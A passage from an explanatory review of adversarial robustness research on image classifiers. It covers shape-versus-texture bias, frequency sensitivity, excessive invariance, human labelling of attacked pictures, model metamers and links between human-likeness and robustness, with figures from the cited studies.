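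They then changed the training to subtract the scores that the network gives to the background alone. The resulting network's attention overlapped more with the object and less with the background. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.70%, compared with 40.18% for inverse training. This gain of only 1.5 percentage points would have shown little about the change in attention.

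The same group repeated the finding in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They also removed the backgrounds from 50 pictures in each ImageNet class and measured how accuracy changed. Accuracy fell a lot for some classes, but fell only a little or even rose for others. Luo and colleagues concluded that backgrounds can help as well as mislead, and that training a network to ignore them all discards useful information.

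### What adversarial training changes at high and low frequencies

Adversarial training makes a network much less sensitive to high-frequency patterns. In Yin and colleagues' single-wave test, an adversarially trained network withstood high frequencies much better than a standard one but did worse at the very lowest. With noise restricted to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the robust one. *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* (2022) reported the same trade-off for another adversarially trained network.

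Filtered photographs gave a similar result. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) tested networks on filtered pictures from Caltech-256, a collection of about 30,600 photographs, using only pictures that each network had labelled correctly before filtering. With only low frequencies left, a robust network still labelled 71.1% correctly, compared with 15.8% for a standard network. With only high frequencies left, the robust network labelled 3.6% correctly and the standard network 16.5%.

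This is some of the best evidence that adversarial training makes networks depend less on fine pixel patterns. But it doesn't show that they depend less on backgrounds or colour, because a blue sky, a green field and overall brightness are low-frequency patterns.

Yin and colleagues also found that the perturbations that fooled the standard network were spread across frequencies, while those that fooled the robust network were concentrated in low frequencies, as natural pictures are. They suggested that this might explain why the gradients of robust networks look meaningful, since methods for visualising networks also produce clearer pictures by favouring low frequencies.

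### Fog, contrast and blur

The same pattern affects how networks cope with ordinary damage to pictures. CIFAR-10-C is a set of CIFAR-10 test pictures with common corruptions such as noise, blur and artificial fog, each at five levels of severity. Yin and colleagues compared a standard network, an adversarially trained one, and one trained with AutoAugment, which applies a varied mixture of ordinary image changes during training. The table gives average accuracy over the five levels:

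| Test pictures | Standard | Adversarially trained | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.26% | 87.25% | 96.93% |
| Shot noise (random speckles) | 67.73% | 82.75% | 78.34% |
| Glass blur | 56.77% | 80.17% | 76.21% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.73% | 82.13% | 88.40% |
| Changed contrast | 82.25% | 77.00% | 95.26% |
| Fog | 89.97% | 72.63% | 94.63% |
| All corruptions | 77.28% | 80.95% | 86.13% |

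Adversarial training helped with noise and blur, which mostly affect high frequencies, but hurt with fog, which changes the picture gradually over large areas. In fog, the robust network kept 83% of its accuracy on unaltered pictures, while the standard network kept 93%. The robust network also scored lower when contrast was changed, but this is less informative because it was less accurate on unaltered pictures too, and it kept a slightly larger share of that accuracy than the standard network did. Earlier work by Nicolas Ford and colleagues found a much larger loss at the most severe level of contrast change, from 85.66% to 55.29%.

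Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on how one combines the results. Average accuracy rose from 77.28% to 80.95%, but the mean corruption error, a standard score on which lower is better, worsened from 100 to 108. This score is the average, across corruptions, of a network's error rate divided by the standard network's. For brightness changes, the error rate rose from 5.07% to 12.95%, a ratio of 2.55, which outweighs a large improvement on glass blur, where the ratio was 0.46.

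Frequency only partly explains robustness. Yin and colleagues trained a network on pictures with random noise that had the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves but worse at recognising pictures in fog. In the most severe fog, its accuracy was 46.26%, compared with 74.29% for the standard network. Fog has a structure that noise of the same frequencies lacks, so robustness to one didn't carry over to the other. AutoAugment did best on average across common corruptions without any attacks in training, so a good result on these corruptions isn't a sign of adversarial robustness.

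### Does adversarial training replace texture with shape?

Texture is the fine surface pattern of an object, such as fur or wrinkled skin. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues made "cue-conflict images", which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly answered "cat", while standard convolutional networks (CNNs) tended to classify the image as "elephant".

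Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, gave 1,200 of these pictures to three standard networks and three robust ones trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. Depending on the network, between 27% and 44% of the answers matched neither the shape nor the texture. Of the rest, the standard networks chose the shape about 25% of the time and the robust ones 67%. These percentages measure which cue a network favours when the two conflict, not how well it recognises either.

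Removing one cue at a time measures recognition more directly. Chen and colleagues altered ImageNet pictures that both the standard and the robust version of a network had labelled correctly. For ResNet-50, the results were:

| Alteration | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random artistic textures | 10.68% | 15.62% |
| Pure black and white | 16.96% | 53.89% |
| Silhouettes | 3.95% | 22.30% |
| Patches in random order | 58.04% | 34.46% |

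The robust network did better than the standard one when the texture was missing and worse when shuffled patches destroyed the overall shape. Most results for the other two designs agreed, although the robust GoogLeNet did slightly worse than the standard one on images with artistic textures. The robust network still misclassified more than three quarters of the silhouettes, so the fact that it relies more on shape than texture doesn't mean that it recognises shapes well.

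Zhang and Zhu tested whether lower accuracy could explain such results. They limited the training of one standard network so that its accuracy was close to that of the robust networks. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the fully trained standard network labelled 7.25% of the pictures with artistic textures correctly and this underfitted one 7.16%, while a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 labelled 18.81% correctly. Lower accuracy alone therefore does not explain the robust network's higher score.

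Zhang and Zhu's results also show that the use of shape is only loosely tied to measured robustness. Training with a budget of only 1/255 brought most of the improvement on pictures with altered textures. The resulting network labelled 18.31% of them correctly, almost as many as the network trained with 8/255. But when they attacked both networks with a budget of 8/255, the first kept 0.18% accuracy and the second 14.25%.

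The type of attack used in training matters too. Zhang and Zhu trained another network against small spatial distortions instead of changes to pixel values. It was about as easy to fool with ordinary ℓ∞ attacks as a standard network, and its gradients did not resemble those of networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations.

A model can prefer shape to texture and still rely more on backgrounds. The outline of a cow and a large patch of green are both broad patterns that small perturbations leave intact. Cue-conflict images compare shape with texture, and shuffling the patches disrupts the layout of both the object and the background, so neither test can separate reliance on the object's shape from reliance on the background. A network could therefore get a high shape score and still mislabel a cow on a beach.

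### What changes inside the network?

Chen and colleagues looked for the source of the change by examining the networks' filters, small grids of weights that respond to local patterns. The robust versions of AlexNet and GoogLeNet had smoother filters, meaning that neighbouring weights differed less. In the first layer of AlexNet, the robust filters blocked much of the random noise that the standard filters let through. A smooth filter gives neighbouring pixels similar weights and adds them together, so faint patterns of alternating sign cancel out.

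Smoother filters can make a network less sensitive to small perturbations even if it has learned nothing new about objects. But they don't fully explain robustness, since the robust ResNet-50's filters were slightly less smooth on average than the standard version's.

Inside the networks, many units changed from detecting objects to detecting simpler things such as colours and textures. Most units in the robust networks had no strong bias towards shape or texture, even though the networks as a whole were biased towards shape. Units that detect textures could also help a network recognise shapes. So a bias towards shape in the networks' answers doesn't show that they have learned separate features for ears, legs or whole animals.

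### Were standard networks really relying on texture?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the usual interpretation of cue-conflict images. They point out that the added texture often contains colours and pieces of outline from the second object, and that it covers the background as well as the first object. A network that adds up local evidence across the picture will therefore accumulate more evidence for the texture class. In the original experiment, people also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

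Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They smoothed out texture, removed colour, or cut the picture into squares and shuffled them. A three-by-three grid disrupts the overall shape, while a six-by-six grid also breaks up smaller parts. They showed the same 800 pictures to twenty people, each of whom saw only one version of each picture.

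A standard ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% with the coarse shuffle, but only 28% with the fine shuffle, compared with 76% for people. Burgert and colleagues concluded that standard CNNs rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, rather than texture.

Their comparison used alterations that were not equally strong. On ImageNet pictures, the researchers found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the fine shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Part of the 80% may therefore come from the remaining texture. The researchers also chose most of the pictures because a ResNet50 was very confident about them, so these pictures were probably easier than typical photographs.

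The dispute affects how to describe what adversarial training changes. Standard networks do well on shuffled patches, and Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that they rely on texture. If Burgert and colleagues are right, the networks may instead recognise small shapes within the patches. Adversarial training might then shift a network from local shape to overall shape, rather than from texture to shape. Burgert and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle this, because the networks they list don't include adversarially trained ones.

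### Vision transformers and CLIP

Much of the difference between CNNs and people may come from older training methods. Burgert and colleagues tested a ResNet50 trained with a modern recipe, which alters the training pictures in more varied ways. It kept 62% of its accuracy with the fine shuffle, compared with 28% for a ResNet50 trained with the older recipe. ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, kept 65%. Vision transformers, which compare distant parts of a picture directly, also tended to depend less on local shape than older CNNs.

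Models trained on pictures together with text, such as CLIP, came closest to people in how much they relied on each cue. But CLIP also matches noisy, meaningless patterns with captions, so a model can use shape, texture and colour in roughly human proportions and still respond to patterns that people can't interpret.

The features a model relies on can depend on the kind of images it was trained on. Burgert and colleagues found that models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. In these fields, colour or texture may be what identifies the object. The colour of a stained tissue sample can help with a diagnosis, but it is a shortcut if it only indicates which laboratory prepared the sample.

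## Do robust models ignore the same changes that people ignore?

A classifier can get an altered picture wrong in two ways. It may change its answer when it shouldn't, as when faint speckles turn "cat" into "dog", or it may keep its answer when it should change it, as when it still answers "cat" after someone has replaced the cat with a dog. Robust accuracy measures only the first kind of error, because it counts an answer as correct when it matches the picture's original label, on the assumption that this label still fits the altered picture.

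Step 3 of the argument from robustness makes the same assumption, that people are invariant to the perturbations in Δ because researchers chose Δ to include only changes people ignore. If some of those perturbations change what people see, a robust model has learned to ignore something people notice.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, gave this neglected fault its name. Let f(x) be the model's label for a picture x, let o(x) be the label people give it, and suppose the two agree. An altered picture x* then reveals

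- oversensitivity if f(x*) ≠ f(x) although o(x*) = o(x)
- excessive invariance if f(x*) = f(x) although o(x*) ≠ o(x)

An invariance-based adversarial example is a picture changed enough that people would label it differently, while the model's label stays the same. A program that labels every picture "cat" is never oversensitive to small changes, but it also ignores changes that should alter the label.

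Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) showed in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that a nearly perfect classifier can have both faults. The task was to tell points on a 500-dimensional sphere of radius 1 from points on one of radius 1.3. Their classifier measured each point's distance from the centre but left out 10 of the 500 coordinates, which rarely changed its answer on ordinary test points.

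If a point on the inner sphere has zeros in all ten ignored coordinates, adding 0.83 to one of them moves it to the outer sphere, since 1² + 0.83² is about 1.3², but the classifier's answer stays the same. Moving a point along the outer sphere until much of its length lies in the ignored coordinates doesn't change its true class, but the classifier now labels it "inner". Ordinary attacks found errors only on the outer sphere and invariance attacks only on the inner one, so either attack alone would have missed the errors on the other sphere.

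### Changing the picture while the output stays fixed

An ordinary network discards information at every layer, which makes it hard to find out what it ignores. Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem with an invertible network, in which every step can be undone, so the picture can be calculated from the final output. That output contains as many numbers as the picture. The first 1,000 are the scores for the ImageNet classes, and the rest don't affect the network's answer. The network mislabelled 29.50% of the ImageNet test pictures, about as many as a standard ResNet18 (30.43%).

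They altered pictures in three steps:

1. Run photograph A through the network and keep its class scores.
2. Run photograph B through the network and keep all the other numbers.
3. Join the two lists and run the network backwards.

The resulting picture looks like B, but the network gives it exactly the same 1,000 scores as A. The method worked on MNIST and ImageNet, and the researchers could pair almost any content with almost any set of scores. In a colour picture 224 pixels wide and high, the scores would make up less than 1% of the list, and nearly everything a person sees depends on the rest. Invertibility is not the cause, because a gradient search produced the same failure in a standard ResNet152, which is not invertible, though the scores there matched only approximately.

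Jacobsen and colleagues blamed the usual training loss, which depends only on how well the scores predict the label. Once a few features predict it well, using the others reduces the loss very little. They added a second classifier that is trained to predict the label from the unused numbers, while the network is trained to make this impossible. Information about the class then has to move into the scores. They proved that this works under certain assumptions about how the altered pictures differ from the training data.

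These networks had no adversarial training, and the changes could be of any size. Robust networks do better on a similar test. When Engstrom and colleagues matched an image's representation in a robust network to that of a target photograph, the resulting image usually looked like the target. Adversarial training therefore seems to reduce excessive invariance to large changes, but it can increase excessive invariance to small ones, within or close to the perturbation budget.

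### Changing a digit within the budget

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes to an image that make people label it differently. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits and the only image dataset on which networks withstood fairly large perturbations.

For each test digit, their program searched the training digits of other classes for the closest match, rotating them by up to 20 degrees and also shifting, slanting and resizing them. For the ℓ∞ budgets, it then moved every pixel of the test digit towards the match as far as the budget allowed. For the ℓ0 version, which counts changed pixels, it grouped the differences into clusters and kept only the clusters needed to change the digit. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. One of the researchers also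 altered 50 digits by hand, using an editor that enforced the ℓ∞ budget.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on the same new label:

| Change to the digit | People agreed on a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, typically 25 pixels | 55% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3, by program | 21% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4, by program | 37% |
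| ℓ∞, 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The program used no information about the networks to be tested, so the same pictures could test all of them. The next table shows how often each network's label matched the new human label, only for pictures that people had relabelled. The generative classifier by Schott and colleagues learns a separate model of each digit.

| Network | ℓ0 | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ∞, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
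| Standard | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 budget 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Designed to resist ℓ0 changes | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| Generative classifier | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Generative classifier, thresholded input | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Every robust network did worse than the standard one on every set. The figures for the 0.3 budget are rough because they are based on only about 21 pictures (21% of 100 digits), so each picture changes the result by nearly five percentage points. The standard network didn't match human vision well either, as it missed two thirds of those changes. Some comparisons also go beyond the robustness claimed for a defence, such as testing the network trained with a budget of 0.3 on changes of 0.4.

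Thresholding can make a classifier robust to small pixel changes but also insensitive to changes that people notice. Raising a line of black pixels to 0.4 draws a grey stroke that a person can see, but a program that sets every value below 0.5 to zero deletes the stroke. In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues gave the example of a 1 and a 4 that become identical after thresholding.

Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with ℓ∞ budgets of up to 0.4, and those trained with larger budgets agreed less often with people's new labels. The networks also missed meaningful changes larger than their training budget, although their robustness to ordinary attacks did not extend as far. A network trained with a budget of 0.3 kept 92% accuracy under ordinary attacks at that budget but only 7% at 0.4. Yet a network trained with a budget of only 0.2 was already worse than a standard one on the relabelled digits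 at 0.3 and 0.4.

Even a network with mathematically proven robustness can ignore changes that people notice. One network came with a proof that it would keep the correct label for at least 87% of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by the program within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the label stays the same, and for many of these pictures the label should have changed.

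### Features that are too robust

Such a network can still do well on ordinary test digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to "overly-robust features", which predict the label in the dataset and stay the same under perturbations large enough to change the object itself.

They illustrate the idea with a simple task. One feature, x₁, is always +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. A second feature, x₂, is +1 or −1, and in the real world it matches the label barely more often than chance. But people clean the datasets they assemble, for instance by centring the digits and leaving out unusual ones, which can strengthen accidental correlations. Suppose that x₂ matches the label in 95% of the cleaned data.

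A classifier that uses only x₂ then has 95% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.99, because no change of that size can turn +1 into a negative number. But a change of just over 0.5 to x₁ reverses the true label. An attacker can therefore make the classifier wrong on every example without changing its output.

MNIST seems to contain such features. The number of bright pixels is presumably a poor guide to whether a digit in general is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well and withstands changes of 0.4. It is a robust shortcut, like the grass behind the cows. The grass causes errors when the scene changes, but an overly-robust feature can cause them within the perturbation budget.

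Developers who know which features should not matter can vary them during training. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that an attacker had first rotated and shifted, then perturbed. This made high robust accuracy harder to reach at large perturbation budgets, as one would expect if that accuracy had partly depended on shortcuts based on those features. The networks also agreed with people more often, though those trained with large budgets still agreed with people less often than a standard network did.

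### From digits to photographs

MNIST is unusual because its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 or 0.4 is about ten times the 8/255 common for colour photographs. A change of 8/255 rarely draws a visible stroke. Tramèr and colleagues could not repeat their experiment on photographs because no network in 2020 withstood large perturbations of them. They argued that the problem would appear there too as networks became more robust.

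Their general reason is that no simple measure of distance matches human judgement. In one ImageNet photograph, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible. A model whose prediction stays the same under every change of that length will therefore miss the pineapple, and the same problem arises in any picture with a small object.

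A distance measure would avoid this problem if every picture were closer to the other members of its class than to any picture from another class. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a measure is as hard as classifying the pictures, because with one you could keep a single example of each class and label any new picture by the nearest example.

Smaller changes can also affect what people see. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a patterned ℓ∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and other work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. Some defences have aimed to resist changes of up to 32/255. None of this shows what happens at 8/255, but a later study tested that limit directly.

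### How well do people label the attacked pictures?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that correctly labelled 93.68% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The accuracy under attack was the best at the time, up from 71.07%.

The attack fooled this network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these pictures and then the originals, and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. The people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals. If both the people and GPT-4 would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, the people's accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46% and GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

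The 90.46% means people got about 64% of the 2,629 pictures right. If "25% lower" refers to percentage points, they got about 89% of the originals right, so they misclassified roughly one in nine even before the attack. The attack would then account for most of the human errors, but not all. Bartoldson and colleagues note that the figure also doesn't measure how well people withstand attacks, because the attack was aimed at the network, not at people.

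They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one got it right with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures no longer showed their labelled class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, for example because a horse now looked like another animal. The rest showed no clear object. Leaving out the 727 pictures raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

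So even at 8/255, some perturbations change what people see, and step 3 of the argument is not strictly true. For about 7% of the test pictures, the benchmark counts as correct a label that people would find wrong or couldn't confirm. Early results suggested that the attacks used in adversarial training create such pictures too. If so, the network learns to ignore some visible changes.

The same data give the argument some support. About 280 attacked pictures fooled the network and most of the people in the same way, as one would expect if the network responded to some of the same features. But these were only about 11% of the pictures that fooled the network. In 72% of the pictures that fooled it (1,902), the labelled object was still recognisable by the researchers' rule, so oversensitivity remained the more common fault.

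Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million artificial pictures, and fitted formulas for the loss, one of which takes this form when the artificial pictures are perfect:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants found from the experiments. Making the network larger shrinks the first term, and adding pictures shrinks the second. More computing power does not reduce E, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. They estimate that reaching the human level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

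The predicted limit is close to the human figure, and Bartoldson and colleagues take this as a sign that invalid pictures cause both. The match may be partly luck, because the prediction extends almost nine powers of ten beyond the little over 10²¹ calculations used to train their best network, and the human figure comes from three people who knew the project. The formula also describes only one family of networks and one training method, and a better method could have a different limit.

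### Pictures that a model treats as the same

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues noted in 2020 that claims about robust models and human vision needed experiments with human subjects. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran many such experiments in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an artificial picture that produces nearly the same values in a chosen layer of a network as a natural photograph. Later layers calculate their values from that layer, so their values nearly match too, and the network gives both pictures the same label.

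The researchers made each metamer by starting from random noise and using gradients to adjust it until the layer's values matched those for the original photograph. They kept the result only if the match was far closer than between two random photographs and the network gave it the same label as the original. About 20 people in each experiment then sorted the pictures into 16 categories, where guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

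A robustness test checks whether a model gives the same label to pictures that people can't tell apart. The metamer test reverses the roles, checking whether people give the same label to pictures that the model can't tell apart. Passing one test doesn't imply passing the other.

For ten standard networks, metamers made from the early layers looked much like the original photographs, and people usually recognised them. People's accuracy fell from layer to layer and was close to chance at the last layers, where many of the metamers looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without labels, networks trained to rely more on shape by using pictures with altered textures, and networks that recognise spoken words, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

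People recognised the metamers of all five adversarially trained vision networks in the main comparison significantly more often than those of the standard networks. Training with random perturbations of the same size had no such effect. Adding a preference for smooth pictures to the search made a standard network's metamers easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training did, so smoothness alone doesn't explain the improvement. People still could not fully recognise the late-layer metamers of any robust network, and having only 16 categories to choose from made their scores higher than they would have been with a free choice.

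More robust networks did not clearly have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 standard and robust vision networks, robustness and metamer recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but most of that came from the difference between networks with adversarial training and those without. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant, though a sample this small could have missed a moderate correlation. Feather and colleagues concluded that something about adversarial training other than robustness itself makes the metamers recognisable.

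They supported this with two modified versions of AlexNet that seemed equally robust. One blurs its values before reducing their number, and the other, VOneAlexNet, begins with filters modelled on the brain's first visual area. The blurring network's metamers were much more recognisable, mainly at the middle layers. This comparison depends on the robustness figures being right, but researchers in a later study, described below, suspected that earlier tests had overstated the robustness of networks with VOneAlexNet's kind of first stage. They left these networks out of their study because AutoAttack would not run on them properly.

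Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The other networks generally failed to recognise those from the late layers of a standard ResNet50, which means that much of what the ResNet50 ignores is specific to it and not required by the task. They recognised the metamers of robust networks more often. Across 219 layers of various vision networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were mostly the ones that people recognised too. Adversarial training therefore seems to remove some of the invariances that are specific to one network.

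A good score on this test is weak evidence by itself. A program that copied its input would pass perfectly, because its only metamers would be the photographs themselves. People may also have private blind spots, but nobody can test this because nobody can read out all the values in a person's visual system. Feather and colleagues doubt that such blind spots are unavoidable, because changes to training and design reduced them in networks.

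### Are more human-like models more robust?

If robustness came from seeing as people do, models that resemble people in other ways should also be harder to attack. Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested this in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, using 144 models' scores on 105 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a public library of tests that compare models with human and animal vision. Neural benchmarks compare a model's internal values with recordings from visual areas of the brain. Behavioural benchmarks compare its answers and errors with people's. Engineering benchmarks measure accuracy on tasks such as recognising distorted pictures.

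The researchers averaged each model's scores within each group and compared them with its accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet. The table gives R², the share of the differences in robust accuracy that a straight-line fit to the average score explains:

| Benchmarks | ε = 0.25/255 | ε = 0.5/255 | ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 0.094 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| Behavioural | 0.057 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
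| Engineering | 0.194 | 0.074 | 0.023 |

At the largest budget, none of the three links was statistically significant. An earlier version of the study, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), covered 118 models and 106 benchmarks and found somewhat stronger links, of up to 0.13, 0.071 and 0.27 for the three groups. The researchers chose these very small budgets because they wanted a wide range of scores, and larger attacks would have brought many models' scores close to zero.

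Some individual benchmarks predicted robust accuracy better than the averages did. At a budget of 1/255, the most predictive neural benchmark measured how closely a model's responses to natural textures match those of V2, the brain's second visual area. The most predictive engineering benchmarks used cue-conflict images and gave higher scores to models that rely on shape over texture. At the smallest budget, models that, like people, had trouble with broken-up or rearranged outlines also tended to be more robust. Many other behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness at the two larger budgets.

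Hoak and colleagues call some of these links strong, but they show the correlations for individual benchmarks only as colours, on a scale from −0.4 to 0.4. If the scale covers all the values, the strongest correlation would account for about 16% of the variation in rank. They also calculated 315 correlations (105 benchmarks at three budgets), and about 16 of these would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. The agreement among several texture and shape benchmarks is harder to explain by chance.

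That agreement may come largely from the adversarially trained models in the sample. Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training makes networks favour shape, so including such models would produce a correlation between shape preference and robustness even if favouring shape did nothing to stop attacks. Adversarial training could also explain why the robust models clustered tightly when the researchers mapped all the models by their benchmark scores, while the fragile ones were spread widely.

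Hoak and colleagues suggest that training models to do better on these benchmarks could make them more robust, but they only compared existing models and did not test this. Feather and colleagues' networks trained on altered textures relied more on shape, yet people found their metamers no easier to recognise, which is a reason for caution about human-likeness more broadly.
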